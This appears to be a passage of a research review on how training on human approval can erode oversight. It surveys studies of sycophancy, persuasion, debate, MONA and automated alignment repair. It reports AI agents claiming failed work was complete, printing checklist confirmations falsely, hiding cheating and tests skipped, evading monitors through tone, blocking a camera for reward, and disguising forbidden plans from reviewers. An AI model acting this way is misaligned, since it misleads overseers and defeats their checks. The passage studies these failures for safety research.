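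In a similar case, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors, but the model reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later found the machines badly configured and asked about it, the model had already detected that the script had failed. In another case, he had several copies of a model work on the same problem and asked one to merge their solutions. One solution blatantly cheated to get a better score. The merging model didn't point this out clearly until he asked, by which time he had spent effort improving the combined version.

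The models were more forthcoming when he asked them directly. In his experience, they hadn't told plain, obviously intentional lies, although one case came close. He had set up a check that let a model finish only after it printed a sentence saying it had completed a checklist, and models sometimes printed the sentence without completing the checklist.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the judge's log depends only on what happened, which leaves out cases where the system itself tells the judge how things went. Greenblatt often read the AI model's own report before anything else. A system that writes the report can leave out a failure without using a special command to suppress an error, and the judge is unlikely to ask about a problem she has no reason to suspect.

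Greenblatt suggests that such models have a fairly general tendency to pursue apparent success at their tasks. He thinks this tendency comes from a mix of habits that earned reward in training and something like motivated reasoning, rather than from a single, clearly represented goal. He suspects the main cause is the way developers score tasks that are hard to check. If a grader notices an obvious failure but overlooks a missing section, a model can score better by skipping the section and not mentioning it.

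The hypothesis explains some details better than a lack of ability does. The models were most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it wasn't immediately clear whether the work was complete, and they seemed reluctant to run tests that might expose flaws in their own work. They also made up excuses, such as being short of time when Greenblatt had set no deadline. But a model, like a person, can overlook a problem until someone points it out. Greenblatt admits that he often couldn't tell poor motives from poor ability, and that he was "doing some psychologizing". He also had no access to the training he thinks is responsible.

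His way of working makes the problem easier to find, because his tasks often fall outside ordinary software engineering and he lets the models run for long periods with little supervision. He saw cheating well over half the time on some such tasks, but he doesn't know how widely that applies. Someone who works closely with a model on routine programming would probably see far less. He had also heard that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

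Greenblatt cites Anthropic's report on its own testing of Mythos Preview, a newer model, which still cheated about 20% of the time on impossible tasks after clear instructions not to. Earlier models cheated at a similar rate, even though he assumes that Anthropic was trying to reduce it. An impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed, so the figure may overstate how often a model cheats on tasks it can do. Chandna and colleagues found the same lack of an honest way to succeed in the reading experiment.

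Greenblatt's essay is useful mainly because it shows that the concern extends beyond small models and artificial users. It is weaker evidence about causes than either experiment. A company could test his explanation by training two otherwise identical models on hard-to-check tasks, grading one carefully and the other quickly, and comparing how often each failed to mention unfinished work.

### Human raters over several months

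None of this evidence shows what happens when the same people keep rating a system that keeps learning from them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators judged isolated answers for a few minutes each. The model wasn't trained on their verdicts, so it couldn't adapt to them. Given a few more weeks, the evaluators might have learned to distrust neat statistics and tangled code.

The simulated users in the other experiment couldn't learn anything, because their instructions stayed the same throughout. Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. Even a ten-exchange conversation is much shorter than a working relationship that lasts half a year. Neither design could detect a lasting change in what people believe.

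Greenblatt is the closest thing here to a long-term overseer, and he became more demanding. He wrote checklists, added AI reviewers, closed loopholes as the models found them, and eventually brought most of the problem of unfinished work under control, with some loss of speed. That is encouraging, but he studies AI safety for a living and was looking for this kind of failure. The reports also sometimes misled the AI reviewers he relied on to check them.

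A decisive experiment would need a system that can do the work correctly, judges who could check the work properly if they had time, and correct answers known only to the researchers. The researchers would retrain one copy of the system on the judges' ratings every few weeks for perhaps six months, and train a second copy on the correct answers. Some judges would have ten minutes for each piece of work and others two hours, with access to the full record.

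After every round, the researchers would show work from both copies to the regular judges and to new ones who had never dealt with either copy. If the new judges accepted more and more wrong work from the copy trained on ratings, but not from the other, training on approval would be teaching the system to mislead. If only the regular judges became easier to fool, the change would be in the judges. If the copy trained on ratings became more accurate and its remaining mistakes stayed as easy to spot, the result would support Chandna and colleagues' view that honest work usually wins when it is possible.

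The researchers could then reduce how much the judges see, step by step, until higher ratings no longer come with better work. Christiano's account predicts that this point exists and that AI systems will push more and more important work past it. The experiment could find the point for a given task and show how much extra checking it would take to move it.

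## Whether systems that please people change what those people believe

Epistemic capture requires a lasting change in what a reviewer believes, caused by dealing with a system that pleases her. Approving a bad piece of work is not enough, because she can do that and still keep the same standards. Most of the research on this concerns sycophancy, and two large experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, flattering replies left people surer that they were right than critical replies did. In the other, talking to a mildly flattering chatbot moved people away from what they had been inclined to do.

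### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the person asking. They gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with human answers, counting only those that clearly took a side. People endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is also a gap in percentage points. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

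The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected only posts with that verdict, so the human figure is zero by design, and any adviser who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would look sycophantic. They got similar results when they compared the models' answers with the judgments of paid online workers.

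They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic version endorsed people about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

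| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right: difference after sycophantic replies | Willingness to repair: difference after sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a supposed human or AI author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. When writing to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Warm wording made no difference to their judgments. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI system trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labeling replies as AI-written might therefore offer little protection.

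Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Many called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" even when it had only repeated their own view. This is closer to epistemic capture than a wrong opinion about a quarrel would be, because the flattery had improved people's opinion of the adviser. However, each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between the two.

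### Advice about thirty other decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested a much wider range of choices. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much to give a stranger, what a company would earn and what tax someone owed. Most decisions affected their pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice straight away. For others, they first talked for up to four minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

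Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, using standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary.

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly equally toward the other. The more flattering version left the gap almost the same as without a chat. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the estimated gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, deciding what to pay for coffee, showed even marginal evidence of a wider gap. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

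Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the chats outweighed the flattery. Someone inclined to buy more shares has probably already thought of the main reasons to do so, so one overlooked reason against it may count for more than another reason in favour. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot.

The more flattering chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, but it seemed to reduce their errors less. The difference in errors wasn't statistically significant in every analysis. If it is real, a reviewer with a flattering assistant could feel more certain of her verdict than one with an ordinary assistant, despite having less reason to be.

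Participants liked the more flattering chatbot very slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though the second difference is only weakly significant.

### Why the two experiments seem to clash

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with critical ones, and every group received a reply. Their percentages for the live chats imply that people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. The whole difference could come from criticism, if people would have rated themselves 5.2 without any chat, or from flattery, if they would have rated themselves 4.2. The researchers say they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval, but a group that received no reply could have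 shown which explanation was right.

Both experiments compared more flattery with less, and in both, the extra flattery pulled people toward what they already thought. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot had narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, and the extra flattery cancelled about 0.18 of that. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an ordinary chatbot pulls people toward their existing views overall, and in their tasks it didn't.

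The task matters too. A chatbot helping with a tax estimate has the rules and can do the sum, but in a quarrel it gets only one side's account. People also care more about being decent than about forecasting a company's earnings. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose to ask about ambiguous situations so that people's beliefs could change. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where someone's identity or ego is involved. The moral decisions in their study showed no such pattern, but these involved giving a stranger part of three dollars, which reveals little about a person's character.

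The studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, mostly for real money, while Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on ratings and intentions. Someone who says she won't apologize may still do it later. The messages to the other person suggest that the effect goes somewhat beyond ratings, although nobody had to send one.

The results on preferences are also compatible, because people may like being endorsed more than being criticized, yet not want more endorsement than chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may be near the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, training on users' approval would tend to keep it there instead of raising it without limit, but wouldn't remove it. The failed GPT‑4o update is a reason not to rely on this too much, because users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like a version that was much more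 sycophantic than usual.

An overseer does both kinds of task. Checking a benefits calculation resembles the tax estimate, and a chatty assistant might improve the result. When she has to decide whether a project she has championed is failing, the task is more like the quarrel.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Neither experiment covers the long private conversations in which some people have formed badly mistaken beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or hand over personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

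Sharma and colleagues call these ratings "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone believes afterwards. Under their definitions, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, endorsing a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| What the ratings covered | Share of conversations |
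|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe risk of handing over moral judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe risk of handing over personal decisions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Any of the three risks, moderate or severe, in relationship and lifestyle conversations | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health or about society and culture | about 5% each |
| The same, in software conversations | below 1% |
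| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Most of the distortion they found came from agreement with the user, and outright invention was rare. For example, a user might describe a colleague's odd behaviour as evidence of a plot and ask whether that sounded crazy. Claude would confirm the suspicion, and the user would treat the confirmation as further evidence. Many of these conversations ran to 30 exchanges or more. Most users who showed signs of adopting a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so relying on complaints would miss them.

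The rates are uncertain. Many people never return to report a bad outcome, which would make the figures for actual harm too low. But the classifier could also have inflated them, because wrongly flagging even one conversation in 2,000 would add 0.05 percentage points, a meaningful amount for an outcome this rare. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels. A rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

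In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average. Part of the difference may come from the kind of conversation, since people discussing personal troubles may be more generous than people fixing software. Still, training a model on those clicks would reward the replies that received them, whatever the users' reasons for clicking. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

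The share of risky conversations in the feedback data seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The rise may reflect changes in the models, in who leaves feedback, or in how much those people trust AI.

### How a rational user can reach a false belief

One might think that only careless or vulnerable people could be misled by agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to test this. A Bayesian reasoner treats a belief as a probability and updates it by the correct amount whenever new evidence arrives. Their simulated user wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, which it is, and starts out undecided at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

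1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the claim is false.
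4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, because a fact suggesting the vaccine is safe is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if it is safe (60%) as if it is not (40%). To reach 99% confidence in the wrong answer, she must hear at least 12 more reports for it than against it. An impartial chatbot will produce a lead that large by chance in less than 1% of conversations. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of all users end up sure of the falsehood, even though the chatbot has no aim of convincing them of anything in particular. An early report in favour of the false view makes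 the user slightly more likely to voice that view next time, and the chatbot then gives her another report in its favour.

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot from saying anything false. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to report. When the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot reports a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot reports a supporting fact unless both available facts point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time, so it supports the false view 64% of the time. If more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic, a user who keeps voicing the false view will hear more true facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic.

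The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She then estimated how sycophantic it was while also working out whether the vaccine was safe. This helped a great deal, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did, while heavy sycophancy was easier to detect. When the chatbot could report only true facts, she found its bias harder to recognize, and it misled her more often than a chatbot that could also make things up.

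The paper's title is more alarming than this last result. The informed user correctly understands how the chatbot works, and a standard result in probability limits how often such a reasoner can become very sure of something false. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most about 1%. The user who fares badly misunderstands how the chatbot chooses its replies, much like the judge in Lang and colleagues' model of RLHF. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

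The model also leaves out much of what protects people in practice. Its simulated user never asks anyone else, never looks anything up, and treats every reply as fresh evidence. Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is at risk, ordinary people will be too. But some people barely listen to chatbots, which would protect them better than perfect reasoning protects the simulated user. Suspecting flattery doesn't always protect people, though. Two men whose delusions were reported in the news came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions continued.

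With these settings, nobody could reach 99% confidence in fewer than 12 rounds. The chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had four or five messages from each side. Their finding that chatbots help on average over a few minutes is therefore consistent with a small number of people becoming badly mistaken over weeks.

### How well AI can persuade on purpose

Sycophancy strengthens opinions people already hold. Capture also requires the overseer's opinions to move toward whatever favours the system's work, even if the overseer started out sceptical. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models are very good at persuading people who disagree with them, at least when instructed to.

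British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Relative to an unrelated chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI moved it by about 12.9. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

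AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it can deliver quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An institution could try a similar limit on the reports its reviewers receive, although shorter reports would also leave out useful facts.

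These experiments measure how persuasive AI can be when instructed to persuade. They don't show that training on approval would lead a system to use this ability on its overseers, or that a system would use it without being asked. They do weaken the argument that capture is impossible because experts are too hard to persuade. However, the participants were members of the public discussing political issues, and an auditor reading about her own field may be harder to persuade.

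### From short chats to professional oversight

Nearly everyone in this research was a user who wanted advice, took part for pay or had a conversation for their own reasons. Almost none had the job of deciding whether the system should keep running. Most of the interactions studied were also short. The live chats about quarrels lasted eight turns, the chats about decisions lasted up to four minutes, and Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time.

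Mitchell and colleagues cite both the work on quarrels and the study of Claude conversations as reasons to worry about oversight. That is reasonable when someone supervises a coding agent alone, because that person is both its user and its overseer. A professional reviewer should be harder to influence because she has written standards to follow, colleagues who may disagree and a reputation to protect. But she may also deal with the same system every day for years, and no experiment has tested whether that long exposure matters more than those safeguards. Her mistakes when checking a particular answer are a separate problem, as is whether any change in her beliefs would last after she stopped using the AI.

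A study of this gap would have to distinguish capture from learning, since a reviewer's standards can also change for good reasons. Researchers could give two groups of professional reviewers AI assistants with different defects for six months. One group's assistant would tend to leave out the cost of delays, and the other's would tend to present rough estimates as firm. A third group would do the same job without AI. Before and after the six months, all three groups would grade the same archive of reports written by people, some containing one defect and some the other. The researchers would then point out each defect and ask the reviewers how serious it was.

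If both groups with assistants became better at spotting both defects, the reviewers would have learned something. If each group became more lenient only toward its own assistants' defect, the assistants would have changed the reviewers' judgment. Reviewers who still considered the defect serious once they saw it would have become somewhat less alert, while those who no longer minded it would have changed their standards. Retraining half of the assistants in each group on their reviewers' approvals, as in the proposed test of ordinary decay, would show whether that training adds to the effect of familiarity.

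## Whether overseers helped by AI can still tell good work from work that looks good

A reviewer whose standards have begun to slip could still catch bad work if something showed her what she was missing. Shah's and Shulman's case for repair relies on AI to do this. So far, researchers have mostly tested such help on questions with known answers, where they can count how often people answer correctly.

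### How one system could help people judge another

In the basic proposal, one AI system does the work, others help examine it, and a person decides. An assistant might list a plan's weaknesses, or split a question too big for the person into parts she can check. In a method called debate, two assistants argue for opposite answers in front of her.

Christiano has defended a simple version with a planner and a supervisor. Suppose a city trains a planner to design flood defences. The supervisor answers officials' questions about each design, such as how likely a wall is to fail, and the officials use its answers to score the design. If the supervisor reveals every defect the planner knows about, the planner gains nothing by hiding one.

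One worry is that the planner will become more capable than the supervisor, for example by learning to plan years ahead when the officials have only checked the supervisor's forecasts for the next day. Christiano replies that both can be parts of one model that learns from the same data, so whatever helps the planner predict further ahead can help the supervisor too. He is more concerned that the model might use a fact when planning but not when answering questions.

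This could happen because nobody knows the correct answers to most of the officials' questions, so people have to score the supervisor's answers as well during training. If they tend to prefer reassuring answers, training will favour a planner whose designs look safe and a supervisor that calls them safe. The supervisor then has the same fault it was supposed to correct. Christiano points out that training could always produce a supervisor that simply reports what the model knows, and would produce something else only if that scored better. But if judges can be misled, something else might well score better.

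Critics also expect the supervisor to lose track of the planner once it works through many other programs and helps build its own successors. Christiano thinks this is mostly the original problem repeated with the next system. He argues that if officials can judge the planner's decisions, they can also judge its decisions about successors, and that if they can't, the problem existed before there were any successors.

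### Checking an AI system that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple kinds of help. Participants answered two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. They knew the AI system was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot for several minutes and then answered again. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both options. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT‑4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research, without other AI tools. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT‑4. Another ten people did the research without AI help.

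| Study | What people had | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing (first guess) | 55% |
| First | A chat with the AI | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both options, then a chat | 73% |
| Second | Online research only | 73% |
| Second | GPT‑4's answer, then research | 74% |
| Second | GPT‑4's answer and a research list, then research | 73% |
| Both | The AI's answer, copied every time | 75% |

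No group did better than someone who copied the AI every time, even in the second study, where each participant did roughly 16 hours of research. Neither kind of help made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether people catch the AI's mistakes, which is what matters most for oversight. Someone who copies every AI answer scores 75% and catches none. On the questions the AI got wrong, people in the first study did better if they had read arguments for both options. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so someone should repeat it.

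More worryingly, people in the second study became more confident in GPT‑4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who finds that three of GPT‑4's supporting claims are true may trust its conclusion more, even though the mistake is in the fourth. Another possible reason is that web pages also mislead people on the questions GPT‑4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, a larger group would have to research the same questions without seeing GPT‑4's answer. The group of ten was too small for this, and its members' results varied widely. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, while two others did worse than nearly all of them.

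Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded mainly by using their own knowledge where they had any and copying the chatbot otherwise. That strategy works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, so it will work less well as models improve.

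The experiments used models that are now old, and the help was basic. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points on GPT‑4's research lists were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. Better assistants might help more, but they would also be checking systems that make fewer and subtler mistakes.

### Challenging an answer

In the first study, people often caught a mistake by getting the chatbot to contradict itself. However, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) suggests that when an assistant changes its answer after being pressed, the change may not be evidence that the first answer was wrong.

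Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was real or invented. After each answer, a simulated user said they thought the model was wrong, stated the opposite view and asked it to reconsider. On average, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of trials (13% to 27.5%, depending on the model) and from a wrong answer to a right one in 6.1%. When a model changed its answer, the original had been correct about three times in four. Even asking "Are you sure?" without stating an opposing view changed 4% to 11% of answers.

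The paper's numbers are inconsistent. If 19.4% of trials got worse and 6.1% got better, accuracy should have fallen by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The models were also well behind the best available in 2026, and telling real hotel reviews from fake ones is hard even for people. The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, although accuracy fell for all six models.

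If the pattern holds for newer models, it adds to confirmation bias. An official who doubts a sound warning can talk her assistant out of it and then count its agreement as a second opinion, so the assistant fails to correct her mistake when she most needs it to.

### Two systems arguing in front of a judge

In a debate, one assistant has the job of arguing against whatever the official believes, so the two can't both defer to her opinion. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

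Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known facts in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. People chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. For comparison, others questioned a single adviser, which the researchers had assigned to argue for either the true statement or the false one.

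| What judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from the weighted vote were statistically significant. Discussion after the debate added nothing, since the judges who took part had reached 63.0% before they talked. Carro and colleagues calculated the weighted vote by grouping judgments they had already collected.

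This is good evidence that a debate can move people toward the truth when they start with a false belief, but weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser. The judges who read a debate happened to start about ten points lower, which left them more room to improve. They finished only nine points more accurate than the judges with an adviser, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that size. With groups this small, 57.6% is also not clearly better than tossing a coin.

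The adviser was also easy to outperform, because it argued for the false statement half the time, so anyone who simply trusted it would be right half the time. A real assistant would usually give its best answer, as the AI in Recchia's studies did. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method had done better than judges who were just given a modern model's own answer.

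*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which included claims about COVID‑19, also found that debate did better than an assigned adviser with every kind of judge tested. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right here than in Recchia's second study. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who later joined a discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who said they were at least 75% confident. An institution could act on confident verdicts and review the rest more closely. That would help only as long as confident judges were still more likely to be right, and a debater trained to win would have an incentive to make judges confident whether or not they were right.

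The debaters in this experiment had not been trained to win, so it did not test the main objection to assisted judgment. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that trained AI systems through debate. In one, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced the undeserved reward a system collected, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore slow the exploitation of judges without stopping it.

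Developers might want to replace the human judge with a weaker AI model, because people are slow and expensive. GPT‑5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case and had to agree, they often settled on the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. A panel of identical models can't provide the independent opinion that a captured institution would need.

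### Rewarding one step at a time

Assisted judgment aims to show people more of what a system is doing. Another approach is to stop training from rewarding plans that people can't follow. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shah, propose this in a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what counts toward the choice of each step:

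*Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps*

*MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later*

The system can still learn to take steps that help in the distant future, but only if the overseer expects them to help, because what actually happens later doesn't affect its training.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. In a made-up example of this task, thorough tests and easy ones each earn 5 points for being correct, but the program then earns 6 points if the tests were thorough and 10 if they were easy. Ordinary training therefore favours easy tests, by 15 points to 11. Under MONA, the points for the program don't affect the choice of tests, so training doesn't favour easy ones. In the actual experiment, ordinary training produced high scores but bad programs. MONA produced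 lower scores, but its programs did better on tests the model had never seen.

In a second test, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on each using only its summary. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions. In a third test, a simple simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training over a long enough horizon, it used a box to block the camera that would have ended the task, and then collected the reward twice.

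In all these strategies, an early step is worth taking only because of a later reward. Making an overseer more lenient today so that she approves more next month has the same structure, so MONA would remove the incentive for that too. This matters a great deal for epistemic capture because MONA works even if nobody can detect the manipulation. But selecting systems for long-term user satisfaction would bring the incentive back. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in the loan task, where the hidden signals returned when they based the first step's approval on how a fixed copy of the model would go on to decide.

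A drawback of MONA is that a system trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and suggest better monitoring first. A company that later adopted MONA could fall behind rivals that didn't. The same competitive pressure keeps countries from stopping in Christiano's 2021 story.

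MONA also doesn't correct a judge who is already mistaken. A hospital manager who wrongly believed that shorter handovers between nurses do no harm would give high marks to any step that shortened them, and the system would learn to propose more such steps. If training counted later results, the medical errors this caused might eventually lower the system's score. MONA deliberately leaves those results out, so the manager would have to notice the errors herself and change how she gives approval. The system can also still gain by misleading her about the step she is judging. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy within a single reply, and they expect developers to combine it with methods such as assisted judgment.

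### AI researchers that repair other models

The best evidence that AI can help fix alignment failures comes from failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and made-up facts.

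Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results. They could see their scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) but not the questions. The researchers hid another benchmark entirely and threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

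For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly remained when another AI system tested the models in conversation. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work on, their methods didn't carry over. As with Christiano's sensors, it helped to have several measures that didn't all share a weakness.

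The agents also did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people made proposals. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an AI-run audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to Shulman's prediction that an imperfect model would help improve its more capable successor.

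Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and the monitors ran on the same model as the agents.

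Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks could show whether a fix had worked, without anyone's open-ended judgment. They say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the agents have nothing to aim at when a fault has no benchmark. Epistemic capture would often have no benchmark. If officials have stopped minding that reports leave out the cost of delays, they are unlikely to order a test for that omission, so someone whose standards hadn't changed would have to write one.

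Christiano is fairly optimistic that researchers can reproduce the main dangers in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy works before they become catastrophic. Critics doubt that such remedies will keep working once systems act outside it and store information in places nobody thought to check. The ten repairs support Christiano's view on faults that people have already identified, but have little bearing on those still unnoticed.

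### A test with assistants trained to win

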